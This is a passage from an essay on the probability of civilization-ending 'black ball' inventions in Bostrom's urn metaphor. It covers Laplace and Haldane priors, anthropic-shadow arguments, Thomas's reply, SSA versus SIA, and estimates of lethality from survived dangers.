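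Nuño Sempere pointed out in a comment on *A toy model for technological existential risk* that Laplace's law "always predicts that an event will happen if given enough time". Because the law gives no weight to a share of exactly zero, it makes a black ball certain in the long run, however long the safe record. Sempere expected that giving some weight to that possibility would eventually bring the chance of extinction close to zero, and in Haldane's version it does. With half the weight on a share of zero (k = 1/2), the chance of ever drawing a black ball after 250 safe draws is only 1 in 252.

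But that figure depends heavily on what counts as one draw. For the record since 1750, counting each year as a draw favors "no black balls" by 251 to 1, while counting each $1 billion of GDP as a draw favors it by 3.94 million to 1. Civilization's survival since 1750 can't be thousands of times stronger evidence just because it is counted in smaller units.

The cause is the half of the prior that Haldane spread uniformly. Half of that probability is on black-ball shares above 50 percent, which would make even ten safe draws in a row very unlikely. A long safe record therefore easily refutes the uniform alternative, but hardly anyone who believes in black balls thinks they are anywhere near that common.

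### Few black balls or none

Wagenmakers and colleagues also give a version of the calculation that can assume black balls are rare if they exist. If we expect a share of about 1 in 100, then 250 safe draws favor "no black balls" by 3.5 to 1. If we expect about 1 in 1,000, they favor it by only 1.25 to 1, and at 1 in 10,000 by 1.025 to 1. Starting from even odds, the probability that there are no black balls is then 78, 56 or 51 percent, compared with Haldane's 99.6 percent.

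The urn of a million balls shows the whole range of possible conclusions. Each row of this table assumes the same 1,000 safe draws.

| Prior | "No black balls" before | "No black balls" after |
|---|---|---|
| Every number of black balls equally likely | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| Half on none, half spread evenly from one to a million | 50% | 99.9% |
| Half on none, half on exactly one | 50% | 50.03% |
| A third on none, a third on exactly one, a third spread evenly over the rest | 33% | 50% |

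The second row is weaker evidence that the urn is safe than it looks, because its prior gave exactly one black ball a probability of only 1 in 2 million to begin with. After the draws, that probability is about 1 in a million. The safe draws doubled it because they eliminated so many of the other possibilities. Between none and one, the draws favor none by just 1,000 to 999. Anyone who finishes the calculation confident that the urn doesn't hold exactly one black ball was already confident of that at the start.

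In the last row, the safe draws nearly eliminate the urns with many black balls but leave "none" and "exactly one" at 50 percent each. The probability of the vulnerable world hypothesis falls from 67 to 50 percent, and it would stay close to 50 through many thousands more safe draws.

Broad (1944), writing on the philosopher G. H. von Wright, made a similar point about an enormous bag in which only a few counters are not white. The chance that a very long run of draws is all white can be anything between 0 and 1, depending on how long the run is compared with the size of the bag. Even a large number of white draws isn't enough to show that every counter is white if the bag is much larger.

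Haldane's choice of examples was unlucky in just this way. One was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The other was the claim that no hydrogen atom has an atomic weight between 1.9 and 2.1. He thought there were good but inconclusive reasons to believe it, including very large samples with no exception. Within weeks of his paper being read in Cambridge in December 1931, Harold Urey and colleagues announced the discovery of deuterium, a form of hydrogen that has an atomic weight of about 2.01 and makes up roughly one hydrogen atom in 6,400.

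Jeffreys argued that "any clearly stated law has a finite prior probability", since otherwise no evidence could ever establish it. That is a good reason to give "no black balls" a prior probability above zero, but it does little to settle how far above, because the same argument applies to "exactly one black ball".

Inventions may also have less in common than his examples do. Feathered animals are related and share a body plan, so a single cause could explain why they all have beaks. If possible inventions have no such common cause, their large number makes it much less likely that all of them are safe. Suppose there are ten million, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being black. We would expect ten black balls, and the chance of none is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. We would learn nothing from safe draws about the balls still in the urn, because each color is independent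 of the others.

On the other hand, civilizations are hard to destroy, and most inventions are nowhere near capable of it. Wrinch and Jeffreys thought it absurd to consider a bag of only green balls as likely as a bag with none, since we know that green balls are less common than balls of all other colors combined. Similar background knowledge suggests that black balls are rare. If each of the ten million inventions had a one-in-a-billion chance of being black, there would be a 99 percent chance that none of them was.

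If the colors are independent, the probability that the urn holds a black ball depends on the expected number of black balls, which is the number of possible inventions multiplied by the chance that each is black. Nobody has a good estimate of either. Giving "no black balls" a high prior regardless of how many inventions are possible would require a reason that applies to all of them at once. Perhaps there is no physically easy route to mass destruction, or societies can always adapt in time. Such reasons could be right, but the support for them would come from physics or history, and counting safe draws would add little.

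### Whether a black ball must come out

If the urn does hold a black ball and research continues, Bostrom writes, "we will eventually reach it and pull it out". This is true by definition if the urn is finite and people go on to empty it, but that could take a very long time. If one ball in a million is black and 1,000 safe balls are already out, the chance that the next 1,000 draws include the black one is 1 in 999, and on average it is about 500,000 draws away. At a thousand inventions a year, that is 500 years. If the urn held a trillion balls, the average wait at the same pace would be 500 million years, and something else would probably have ended civilization by then.

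If the supply of possible inventions is endless, it takes a further assumption to conclude that people would eventually draw a black ball. A black ball would be certain to come if black balls made up a constant share of the urn above zero. But if there were only one, or any fixed number, people might never draw one, however long they kept drawing.

A more serious objection is that the metaphor makes disaster look more inevitable than it is, because drawing one ball doesn't change the others. Inventions do change how dangerous later inventions will be. Medical advances over the past century have made a man-made pandemic less of a threat than it would have been in 1900. In the urn, this would mean that some white balls lighten the gray and black ones still inside. If people choose their research with this in mind, they might draw forever without disaster. People who accept the metaphor as it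 stands may therefore want to restrict science more broadly than the danger warrants.

The arithmetic supports this objection if the danger falls fast enough. With a constant 1 percent risk of devastation per century, the chance of avoiding it is 37 percent over a hundred centuries and 0.004 percent over a thousand. But if the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every century, the total risk over all future time is less than 2 percent. Endless drawing makes disaster certain only if the sum of the risks on successive draws grows without limit.

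The risk may not fall like this, because a new invention can also darken a ball. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes missile submarines easy to track. Those submarines help nuclear powers stay at peace, because each side knows that the other could still retaliate after a surprise attack. A tracking device could remove that assurance and make existing nuclear weapons far more dangerous, even if the device itself killed nobody. The objection therefore shows that disaster isn't inevitable, but not that it is unlikely. The objection also conflicts with Broad's second assumption, that nothing but the drawing alters the contents of the bag. If the colors of the remaining balls keep changing, we can learn less about them from past draws.

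The exact version of the hypothesis leaves room for escape, and Bostrom lists four possible ways out:

- restricting technological development
- ensuring that there is no large population with the usual wide range of human motives
- extremely effective preventive policing
- effective global governance

With the plain urn, the only sure protection against an unseen black ball is to stop drawing. Bostrom thinks this "exceedingly unpromising" as a general policy. He counts ideas and institutions as technology, so inventive activity would have to nearly stop everywhere. He considers that unrealistic, and so harmful that it would be an existential catastrophe in its own right.

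## Whether survival is evidence when failure would leave no observers

The calculations so far have assumed that someone would be around to record a black draw. If drawing a black ball kills everyone, any civilization that looks back over its inventions will find that all of them were safe, whether its urn holds no black balls or thousands. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used the name "anthropic shadow" for past catastrophes that no one could observe because they would have left no observers. If our inability to observe such catastrophes affects what we can infer from survival, the clean record may be no evidence about black balls that cause extinction.

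### The case for ignoring survival

Earlier sections took the likelihood to be the probability that n draws are all safe, (1 − s)^n, which is much lower for a dangerous urn than for a safe one. The objector instead conditions on somebody being alive to look back on the draws. The probability that all n were safe is then 1 for every urn, so the record is not evidence for one urn over another.

In the two-urn example, the chance of a black ball is 0.1 percent per draw in one urn and 1 percent in the other, and 500 safe draws gave odds of 92 to 1 for the safer urn. If we must take survival as given, the odds remain even, and the chance of a black ball in the next 100 draws is 36 percent instead of about 10 percent.

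The consequences are more extreme for someone who uses Laplace's rule. Survival would never change their uniform prior, so the chance that the next ball is black would be one half after ten safe draws and still one half after ten million. With yearly draws, they would put the probability of extinction in the coming year at one half, and the chance of getting through the next century at 1 in 101.

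Nuño Sempere raised the objection against Harling's estimates. Suppose the chance of extinction were 10 percent a year. Humanity would have only about a 1 in 275 billion chance of lasting 250 years, but any survivors who applied Laplace's rule would put the risk for the next year at only 0.4 percent. Sempere compared this to a magic trick in which the performer just guesses which card someone has chosen. The trick usually fails, but one time in 52 it works and looks very impressive.

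Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, made the same point about natural disasters. Life on Earth has lasted for nearly 4 billion years, which seems to show that planet-destroying events are very rare. But observers can only ever find themselves on a planet that has escaped so far. Our survival, they argued, does not even seem to rule out that something sterilizes a typical cosmic neighborhood every 10,000 years and that Earth has been extremely lucky. (The shorter version in *Nature* has 1,000 years.)

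That would take extraordinary luck. With one such event every 10,000 years on average, a planet's chance of lasting 4 billion years is e^(−400,000), or about 1 in 10^174,000. The observable universe has far too few planets for us to expect even one to last that long. The argument therefore works only if the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see, or if we accept a principle that our own existence should never surprise us.

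Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that does not depend on Earth's survival. The other planets in the solar system have not turned into black holes or strange matter, and we could have detected it if they had. Vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached, is harder to check because it would spread at the speed of light and nobody would see it coming. To estimate how often it happens, they used the date of Earth's formation. If vacuum decay were common, nearly all civilizations would arise on planets that formed early, but Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that sterilizing events happen less than about once in a billion years.

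This bound does not cover most inventions, because they, like engineered pathogens, are a danger only once people can make them. Particle accelerators are an exception because cosmic rays cause similar collisions naturally. If such collisions could turn the Earth into strange matter, which would be a Type-0 black ball, that would probably have happened long ago. The bound implies an annual risk from accelerators of at most one in a trillion. For other black balls, the equivalent evidence would be the histories of other civilizations, including dead ones, and we have no such histories.

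Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied a milder form of the correction to *Homo sapiens*, which has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes produce extinction at a constant yearly rate μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of about 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is roughly one in a million, so they considered rates that high almost impossible.

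Humans may have needed much of that time to develop language, writing and science, and before then nobody could have estimated anything from fossils. The paper calls the stage at which such estimates become possible "observerhood". To correct for this, the paper calculates how likely a 200,000-year record is, given that humans reached observerhood at some point. On most assumptions the correction is small. If observerhood arrives through a single chance event, the upper bounds on μ rise by less than a factor of two, even if that event is extremely improbable.

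In a very dangerous world, a species has to reach observerhood quickly, before it dies out. Suppose a human species typically lasts a thousand years but typically needs a million to reach observerhood. The few that reach it will mostly do so within a thousand years or so, and will look back on a short history. Our history is long, which counts against a dangerous world even after we correct for the fact that failure leaves no observers.

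The correction can remove the evidence completely only if observers take a fixed time to emerge and cannot arrive early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The bound is no reason for reassurance about nuclear or biological warfare, which our ancestors did not face.

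### Thomas's reply

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the record needs no correction. In his view, what we ought to believe depends on the evidence we have, and whether we could have had different evidence does not matter in itself. He examines two familiar examples of selection bias that seem to show the opposite.

In the first, Sarah fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes. She catches only fish longer than six inches, so she learns almost nothing about smaller fish. Our own situation looks similar, because we could not find a fatal catastrophe in our past, just as Sarah could not find a small fish in her net. But suppose she knows that someone carefully designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. Then the large holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one.

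In the second, David seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is little evidence that the diet is healthy, because David went looking for people who had reached 100. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all ten had reached 100, that would be good evidence.

Once Sarah knows about the holes, she learns nothing more about small fish from her catch. David likewise learns nothing more about the diet from the absence of fatal heart attacks once he knows everyone's age. But it is a mistake not to ask what the holes and the ages themselves show. In the case of the urn, if we already know that we live after the 500th draw and that any black ball would have killed everyone, we learn nothing more from being told that all 500 balls were safe, but people are much more likely to be alive after the 500th draw if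 the urn is safe.

To show that we may use our survival as evidence, Thomas imagines an Earth where, before each generation, there is some unknown chance of an eruption that kills everyone. Jack belongs to the nth generation, for some large n. His contemporary Jill studies Earth's history from Mars, where there is no such danger. She could have found Earth dead, so when she finds it alive, she concludes that fatal eruptions are rare.

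Now suppose that Jack and Jill share everything they know. Both understand the risk from eruptions, and both know that Earth has reached its nth generation and that there is a Jack on Earth and a Jill on Mars. They differ only in that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill". Someone with only the shared knowledge could be either of them, and the natural view is that the two possibilities are equally likely, however common fatal eruptions are. Learning which one they are should therefore not change their estimate of the risk, so if Jill can treat Earth's survival as evidence, Jack can too.

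Thomas argues that Jack, like Jill, could not be sure without looking that there had been no fatal eruption. Jack had to find out that he was an Earthling of the nth generation, and before that he might have been Jill for all he knew.

The weaker step is the assumption that Jill's own conclusion is beyond dispute. The number of people who ever live depends on whether Earth survives, and this can affect her reasoning too. Suppose she does not yet know who she is and thinks the world contains either 10 people or 100. Her chance of being one particular person is 1/10 in the small world and 1/100 in the large one. Learning that she is Jill therefore shifts the odds toward the small world by a factor of ten. Learning who she is might likewise shift her toward a world where fatal eruptions are common and few people ever live.

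Thomas answers that when we know the chance of an event, we should normally assign it that probability, and that we should not give this up because of what we might have thought in the bizarre situation of not knowing who or where we were. The rest of the argument depends on this principle, which Thomas considers compelling but expects to be controversial.

If the principle holds, both of the earlier corrections leave out evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated what 200,000 years of survival shows, given that humans reached observerhood. But reaching observerhood is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. Thomas therefore takes everything we know together: that humans have lasted for t years, and that they became observers within that time. The likelihood of this is

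P(observers by now | survived until now) × e^(−μt)

For natural risks, the first factor does not depend on μ, so it cancels when we compare rates, leaving the original formula, e^(−μt). Even if observers always take exactly 200,000 years to appear, the record still favors a negligible rate over a rate of 1 in 14,000 per year by a million to one.

Thomas finds the same omission in Tegmark and Bostrom's method. They ask what Earth's late formation shows, given that observers evolved, but leave out the absence of vacuum decay in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. Including this fact raises the lower limit on the average time between such events from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years, at 95 percent confidence. Thomas attributes both omissions to base-rate neglect, the same error as judging a medical test result without considering how common the disease is.

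### Counting observers in other civilizations

The disagreement over Jill's first step is part of a wider dispute about how to reason from the fact that we are particular observers. The two best-known rules are the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA). Under SSA, you reason as if you were a random member of a chosen class of actual observers, called the reference class. Under SIA, you favor hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in your situation they imply.

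In *How to Select Observers*, the physicist Robert Garisto (2020) shows how much can depend on such a choice. A prison has a small cellblock with two cells and a large one with six, and you learn that you are in a cell numbered 2. Each block has one such cell, so if you were equally likely to be any of the eight prisoners, the chance that you are in the small block is one half. But if a warden picked a block at random, then picked a random prisoner from it, and that prisoner was in a cell numbered 2, the chance that the warden picked the small block would be three quarters. SSA is like the warden's method, with the universe chosen first and then an observer within it. SIA is like choosing from all the prisoners at once.

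The best-known consequence of SSA is the doomsday argument. Jessica Taylor (2023) illustrates it in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* by supposing that either one billion or one trillion humans will ever live, with equal probability. You find that you are the 45,639,104th. Under SSA, you are a thousand times more likely to have that place if only a billion humans ever live, so you should expect humanity to end soon. Under SIA, the trillion-human world starts out a thousand times more likely because it has a thousand times as many people, and the two effects cancel.

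Suppose that many civilizations exist and do not interfere with each other. They all face the same kind of urn, either the safer or the riskier one, and each keeps drawing until it draws a black ball and dies out. Every surviving civilization has the same number of observers after each draw. We find ourselves in one that has made 500 safe draws.

If the urns are the safer kind, 61 percent of civilizations reach this point, compared with only 0.66 percent if they are the riskier kind. There are 92 times as many observers in our position in the first case, so SIA gives odds of 92 to 1 for the safer urn. The ordinary calculation, which ignored observers, gave the same odds.

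SSA uses the fraction of all observers who live after exactly 500 draws. Civilizations last for 1,000 draws on average with the safer urn and 100 with the riskier one, so the safer urn produces ten times as many observers in total. Because we could have been any of them, the larger total reduces the odds in favor of the safer urn from 92 to 1 to about 9 to 1.

If the reference class includes only observers who have made exactly 500 draws, everyone in it has survived those draws by definition, whichever urn is real, so the odds stay at 1 to 1.

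| Rule | Odds for the safer urn | Chance of a black ball in the next 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 92 to 1 | 10% |
| SSA, all observers | 9 to 1 | 15% |
| SSA, only observers at our stage | 1 to 1 | 36% |

The original objection holds only in the last row. In the middle row, the record is still strong evidence because, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argued, most observers in a dangerous world look back on a short history, since a civilization can ask about its urn after ten draws as easily as after 500. Our history is not short.

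The middle row is more pessimistic than the first because of the doomsday argument. With a uniform prior on the share of black balls, the argument nearly doubles the chance that the next ball is black, from Laplace's 1/(n + 2) to 2/(n + 3). For Harling's yearly draws since 1750, the risk over the next century rises from 28 to 49 percent. But the argument is hard to trust because, taken literally, it also rules out an urn with no black balls, the safest hypothesis, without any sign of danger. Civilizations drawing from such an urn would never end, so they would have infinitely many observers, and the chance of being as early as we are would be zero.

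These differences shrink or disappear if we change the setup. Taylor considers a universe with a single civilization, where a cold war has either a 99 or a 10 percent chance of causing extinction. If the civilization survives, as many people live after the war as before it. For someone living afterward, SSA and SIA both give odds of 90 to 1 in favor of the lower risk, because every history that remains possible has the same population. In the two-urn case, a single civilization that keeps drawing until it dies has an uncertain future population, so part of the doomsday argument applies again and SSA gives about 50 to 1.

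It matters even more whether all civilizations have the same kind of urn. Suppose instead that half have the safer urn and half the riskier one. Out of a thousand civilizations with each urn, about 606 with the safer one and 7 with the riskier one would survive 500 draws. Even someone who counts only observers at our stage would then get odds of 92 to 1 in favor of the safer urn, because nearly all of those observers have it. The objection therefore works only if every civilization faces the same danger. That is plausible if the danger comes from physics, such as an easy route to nuclear explosions, but less so if it depends on a society's institutions or motives.

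### Whether only observers at our stage should count

The objection therefore depends on restricting the reference class to observers at our stage. Toby Crisford reached a similar conclusion earlier in a forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*. When there are many inhabited planets, he could make the argument work only with that reference class. He also asks what "the same stage" would mean outside a toy model. It could be 4.5 billion years into a planet's history, 3.7 billion years into the history of life, or 100,000 years after the start of language.

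Inventions make this worse because we have no definite count even of our own draws, and an alien civilization might invent things in a different order or never discover some of ours. It would be strange if the strength of our evidence depended on whether its 500th invention corresponded to our 500th. Crisford points out that Bostrom himself, in an earlier book on anthropic reasoning, says that scientifically respectable conclusions should not be sensitive to the choice of reference class.

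Jonas Moss, replying to Crisford, defended the objection without relying on a reference class. He imagined someone outside the universe who wants to show us a world with a blue sky and keeps sampling worlds until one turns up. We should then take the blue sky as given, because we would have seen one however unlikely it was. Moss thought we should likewise take our existence as given, since nobody can observe a world in which they don't exist.

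But if there is only one world, nobody samples another when it fails. Moss's story resembles David's search for centenarians, which includes only people who have already survived, whereas a civilization making its first inventions is more like the people David chose when they were young.

Crisford also gives a thought experiment about Russian roulette. You choose at random between two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other only once in 1,000. You pull the trigger and survive. If survival is no evidence, you still have no idea which gun you hold, so before a second round you should be indifferent between keeping it and switching. But a player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. Moss eventually accepted that it is incoherent to take survival as given when forming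 beliefs but not when choosing what to do, and withdrew the defense.

Will Howard similarly changed his mind in the comments on Eli Rose's EA Forum post about Thomas's paper (2024), which has the same title. In Howard's game, a player draws a ball from a jar each round and dies if it is red. After many rounds, the player must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10 percent risk of death. Howard first argued that a surviving player would always think the jar was safe, even if 20 percent of its balls were red. That is true, but a player drawing from that jar would almost never survive to make the choice. After simulating the game, he agreed that ordinary Bayesian reasoning gives the best strategy.

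All 613 surviving civilizations believe that they probably have the safer urn. The 606 that do have it are right, the 7 with the riskier urn are wrong, and we can't tell from the inside which group we are in. The argument was tempting because the method seems to fail every time if we look only at those 7.

In the same discussion, a commenter named Trammell described the rule that would make the record worthless. We would first pick a moment in history at random, then a world in which someone is alive at that moment. Trammell did not think anyone endorses this. Lukas Finnveden suggested that it amounts to SSA with a reference class that changes over time, to include only people at a given stage in young civilizations, but he called this class "kind of wild". He added that Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom never argue for it or mention reference classes, SSA or SIA.

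Finnveden did find a small effect without this unusual class. Suppose there are two planets, and the risk of extinction on each after the first period is either 50 or 10 percent, with equal probability. Someone alive in the second period should give the higher risk a probability of 35.7 percent under SIA and 38.5 percent under SSA. Trammell replied that the difference between these figures is what remains of the doomsday argument, and the two largely agreed. This effect is separate from the claim that survival is no evidence, which would leave the probability at 50 percent.

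More recent work also gives reasons to reject the narrow class. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose a method that considers both how likely a particular observer is to exist and how likely that observer is to be selected from a reference class. They argue that the choice of class makes no substantive difference as long as it is large enough for the question. For example, a Welsh person estimating what proportion of people in the United Kingdom are Welsh needs a class that includes at least everyone in the United Kingdom.

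This requirement counts against the restricted class in the urn case. The question is how often civilizations get as far as ours, and a class limited to those that did leaves out the civilizations needed for comparison. If we include all observers, the method of Brewer and colleagues gives the same 9 to 1 ratio as SSA, so even a method with a built-in sampling step does not support the objection.

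Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues more generally that the logic of observer selection applies to any set of things whose selection is uncertain. If that is right, surviving civilizations need no special rule, and we can ask whether they were selected before or after they survived, as we can for David's centenarians.

A parallel dispute concerns the existence of life. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) grants that nobody could observe a lifeless universe, but holds that this does not explain why any life exists. Similarly, it is trivially true that we could not have observed our own extinction, but this does not explain how a civilization with a dangerous urn could have made 500 safe draws.

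I think Thomas is right that never having drawn a black ball is evidence even if drawing one would have killed everyone. Someone who rejects Thomas's principle about chance can use the doomsday argument to weaken that evidence, but they need a very unusual reference class to remove it.

### Why SIA can still be pessimistic

SIA gave the most reassuring answer in the table, but it did so by assuming that civilizations do not interfere with one another. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, consider what happens if some civilizations spread across the universe. An expanding civilization fills the space around it, leaving less room for new ones to arise. We seem to have arisen in an empty region. SIA favors universes with many civilizations like ours, and more of these can arise if few survive to expand.

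Let q be the chance that a civilization at our stage goes on to expand across the universe. Olson and Ord find that, under SIA, we should divide the prior probability of each value of q by q itself, then rescale so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose we initially think that q is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent. The correction makes the lower value nine times as probable as the higher one, and our estimated chance of expanding falls from 50 to 18 percent.

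If expansion requires clearing several independent hurdles that all civilizations at our stage face, the correction lowers the estimated chance of clearing each one. Surviving long enough to develop the technology is one of those hurdles, so the estimated risk of extinction rises, even though civilizations could also fail to expand for harmless reasons, such as not wanting to. Olson and Ord find that only successful expansion would reverse this correction, and by then humanity would no longer need the estimate.

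Olson and Ord treat the rate at which civilizations reach our stage as uncertain by many orders of magnitude. Applied to the two urns, their model can even cancel the reassurance from past draws. If the riskier urn kills most civilizations before our stage, SIA can offset the losses by giving more weight to universes in which more civilizations start out. Only crowding by expanding civilizations limits this effect, so the risk before our stage drops out of the calculation and only the risk after it remains. If a civilization must make 100 more draws before it can expand, the odds become about 2.5 to 1 for the riskier urn, and the chance of a black ball in those draws is 48 percent, which is higher than if we had ignored survival completely.

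Besides SIA, this result requires that expansion across the universe is practical, that the prior on how often civilizations arise is extremely wide, and that all civilizations have the same kind of urn. If expansion is impossible or almost never happens, the correction disappears.

By the same reasoning, the model also predicts that the fastest practical spacecraft will be surprisingly slow, which people may be able to test. Someone who thought top speeds of 10 and 90 percent of the speed of light were equally likely should become 99.9 percent confident in the slower one. If fast travel between the stars turned out to be practical, the pessimism about survival would lose its support.

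SIA also faces the well-known presumptuous philosopher problem. It can make someone almost certain that the universe is full of life from their own existence alone. Brewer and colleagues show this with a related rule that considers only how likely a particular observer is to exist. Starting from a prior that spreads the chance of life evenly over many orders of magnitude, a woman who had spent her whole life in a jail cell could conclude with 99.9 percent confidence that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. The case for counting our survival as evidence is therefore better if, like Thomas's, it does not depend on SIA.

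### Black balls that leave survivors

The dispute concerns only black balls that would leave nobody to record them. A disaster that barely met Bostrom's 15 percent threshold would leave billions of witnesses, and Harling suggested in reply to Sempere that selection effects may not apply in that case.

We can check this with the two urns by supposing that each black ball permanently reduces the population by 15 percent and that invention continues. Most people living after 500 draws from the riskier urn would remember several disasters. A clean record would therefore be surprising even to someone who counted only observers at our stage, and it would favor the safer urn by about 47 to 1. If the population recovered after each disaster, the odds would be the full 92 to 1.

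Several of Bostrom's types of vulnerability would probably leave survivors. A nuclear first strike could devastate civilization without killing everyone, and so could slow environmental damage. Michael Vassar, whom Taylor cites, pointed out that if nuclear wars were very likely but people usually rebuilt afterward, a typical observer would live after the first one and find evidence of mass deaths in the past. We find no evidence of an earlier nuclear war, which counts against that possibility whatever one thinks of the anthropic shadow.

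At the other extreme, a physics experiment that turned the Earth into strange matter would leave no survivors. An engineered pathogen could fall anywhere between, depending on how many people it killed. A disaster might also leave survivors who couldn't reconstruct the history of invention. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest defining observerhood as a species' ability to collect and analyze data on its own survival, and by that definition such a collapse would leave no observers, just as extinction would.

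## What dangerous inventions that were survived reveal

The calculations so far have divided balls into harmless and fatal, but some inventions are neither. The atomic bomb could have destroyed civilization during the Cold War but did not. A dangerous draw is an invention that had a real chance of destroying civilization, whether or not it did. Survivors can count the dangerous draws in their past, which gives them more evidence than survival alone. They can try to estimate how often people invent such things and how likely each one is to be fatal.

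### How survivors might undercount the danger

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, proposed a simple model in which a natural catastrophe happens in a given period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Their example is an eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra some 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced the human population to about 1,000. They suppose that such an eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in any million years and that humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it.

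For the urn, P is the chance that a draw is dangerous, and Q is the chance that civilization survives a dangerous draw. The lethality of a dangerous draw is 1 − Q. The chance that any given draw destroys civilization is P × (1 − Q), which replaces the share of black balls.

If 100 civilizations each make one draw, with P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1, fifty draw something harmless. The other fifty draw something dangerous, and five of those survive. Of the 55 surviving civilizations, five have a dangerous draw in their past, or 1 in 11. Among all 100 civilizations, the rate of dangerous draws is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

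In general, the rate that survivors should expect to see is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

and the true rate exceeds it by a factor of (1 − P + PQ)/Q. For rare events this is close to 1/Q, so a 10 percent chance of survival means an underestimate of almost tenfold. As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and his coauthors concluded that we should have no confidence in historical estimates of events that would certainly kill everyone. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had already published the model and the 5.5 figure.

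If this reasoning is right, it applies to inventions too. Suppose 5 of our 500 draws had been dangerous, each with a lethality of 90 percent. The correction would raise the estimated share of dangerous draws from 1 percent to about 9 percent.

### Why the observed frequency is still a fair guide

Thomas agrees that, given that we survived, the observed frequency of dangerous events points to a higher true rate. But survival is also evidence that such events are rare. Thomas argues that these two effects cancel, so the record as a whole supports a true rate close to the observed one.

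He writes the effects as two formulas, using small letters for particular values of P and Q. If we knew that the true rate was p, and that nothing fatal had happened, we should expect to see dangerous events at a rate of about pq/(1 − p + pq). This is the same formula as before. Going the other way, if we take survival as given and then observe a frequency f, the true rate that best fits this observation is

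f / (q + (1 − q)f)

With q at 0.1, an observed frequency of 1/11 gives a true rate of 1/2, which is the 5.5-fold correction again.

We can check the cancellation with a civilization that has survived 11 draws, exactly one of which was dangerous. Its members know that Q is 0.1 and want to compare two possible values of P, 1/2 and 1/11.

| Evidence | Probability if P is 1/2 | Probability if P is 1/11 | Which value it favors |
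|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving all 11 draws | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| One dangerous draw, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

The second row shows the effect that Ćirković and his coauthors described, which is real but comes after a much larger effect in the opposite direction. The overall odds of 72 to 1 are exactly the same as if a harmless coin had landed heads once in 11 flips. Lethality doesn't affect these odds, because the probability of surviving one dangerous draw is 0.1 whichever value of P is right.

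Both of Thomas's conditional claims can therefore be true, because they start from different knowledge. Someone who knows that P is 1/2 and that civilization has survived 11 draws should expect about one of those draws to have been dangerous, rather than five or six. But someone who has counted one dangerous draw should not conclude that P is 1/2, because civilization would almost never survive 11 draws if P were that high. Survival is even less likely in the earlier case of 500 draws. If 9 percent of draws were dangerous and each had a lethality of 90 percent, the chance of surviving all 500 would be about 1 in 5 billion billion.

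Thomas compares this to a man who flips a coin to find out how often it lands heads. His dog barks at each head with a known probability, but this time it never barks. The silence alone is evidence that there were few heads. But once the man has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the silence.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* has a similar example, in which catastrophes never kill anyone but sometimes turn the sky permanently green. On average, the records of people who still have a blue sky show too few catastrophes. These people should still use the frequency in their records without correcting it, because a blue sky is also more likely if catastrophes are rare.

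The correction would be right in a case Sandberg describes in *Observer selection effects*, where survivors from different planets meet and combine their fossil records. If they don't know how many planets died, they should raise their estimate of the risk, because the records from those planets are missing. A civilization looking back over its own 11 draws has no such gap in its data, because it knows how many draws there were and what happened after each one.

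The observed frequency of events that nobody could survive is always zero, which is too low if their true chance is above zero. Thomas points out that the same is true of a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row. We should still be confident that heads are rare, even though the true chance of heads is probably more than zero. In the forum discussion of Thomas's paper, Trammell similarly compares the problem to estimating the chance of rain in a place where it has never rained. The rule of succession already allows for the true chance being above zero when the observed frequency is zero.

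### Estimating lethality

Thomas assumes that Q is known, but nobody knows it for inventions. We can try to estimate it from the same record, using a more general model from *Anthropic Shadow*. The probability that k of n draws are dangerous and that civilization survives all of them is

C(n, k) × P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k draws are dangerous. The terms containing P are the same as for an ordinary coin. The only term containing Q is Q^k, so we learn about P from the number of dangerous draws and about Q from having survived them.

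Ćirković and colleagues gave both quantities uniform priors. After k survived dangers in n draws, the average estimate of P is then (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is close to the observed frequency when n is large. Because this formula uses survival as evidence, it is consistent with Thomas's view of P, although the paper's main conclusion is not. The average estimate of lethality is 1/(k + 2), the rule of succession applied only to the dangerous draws.

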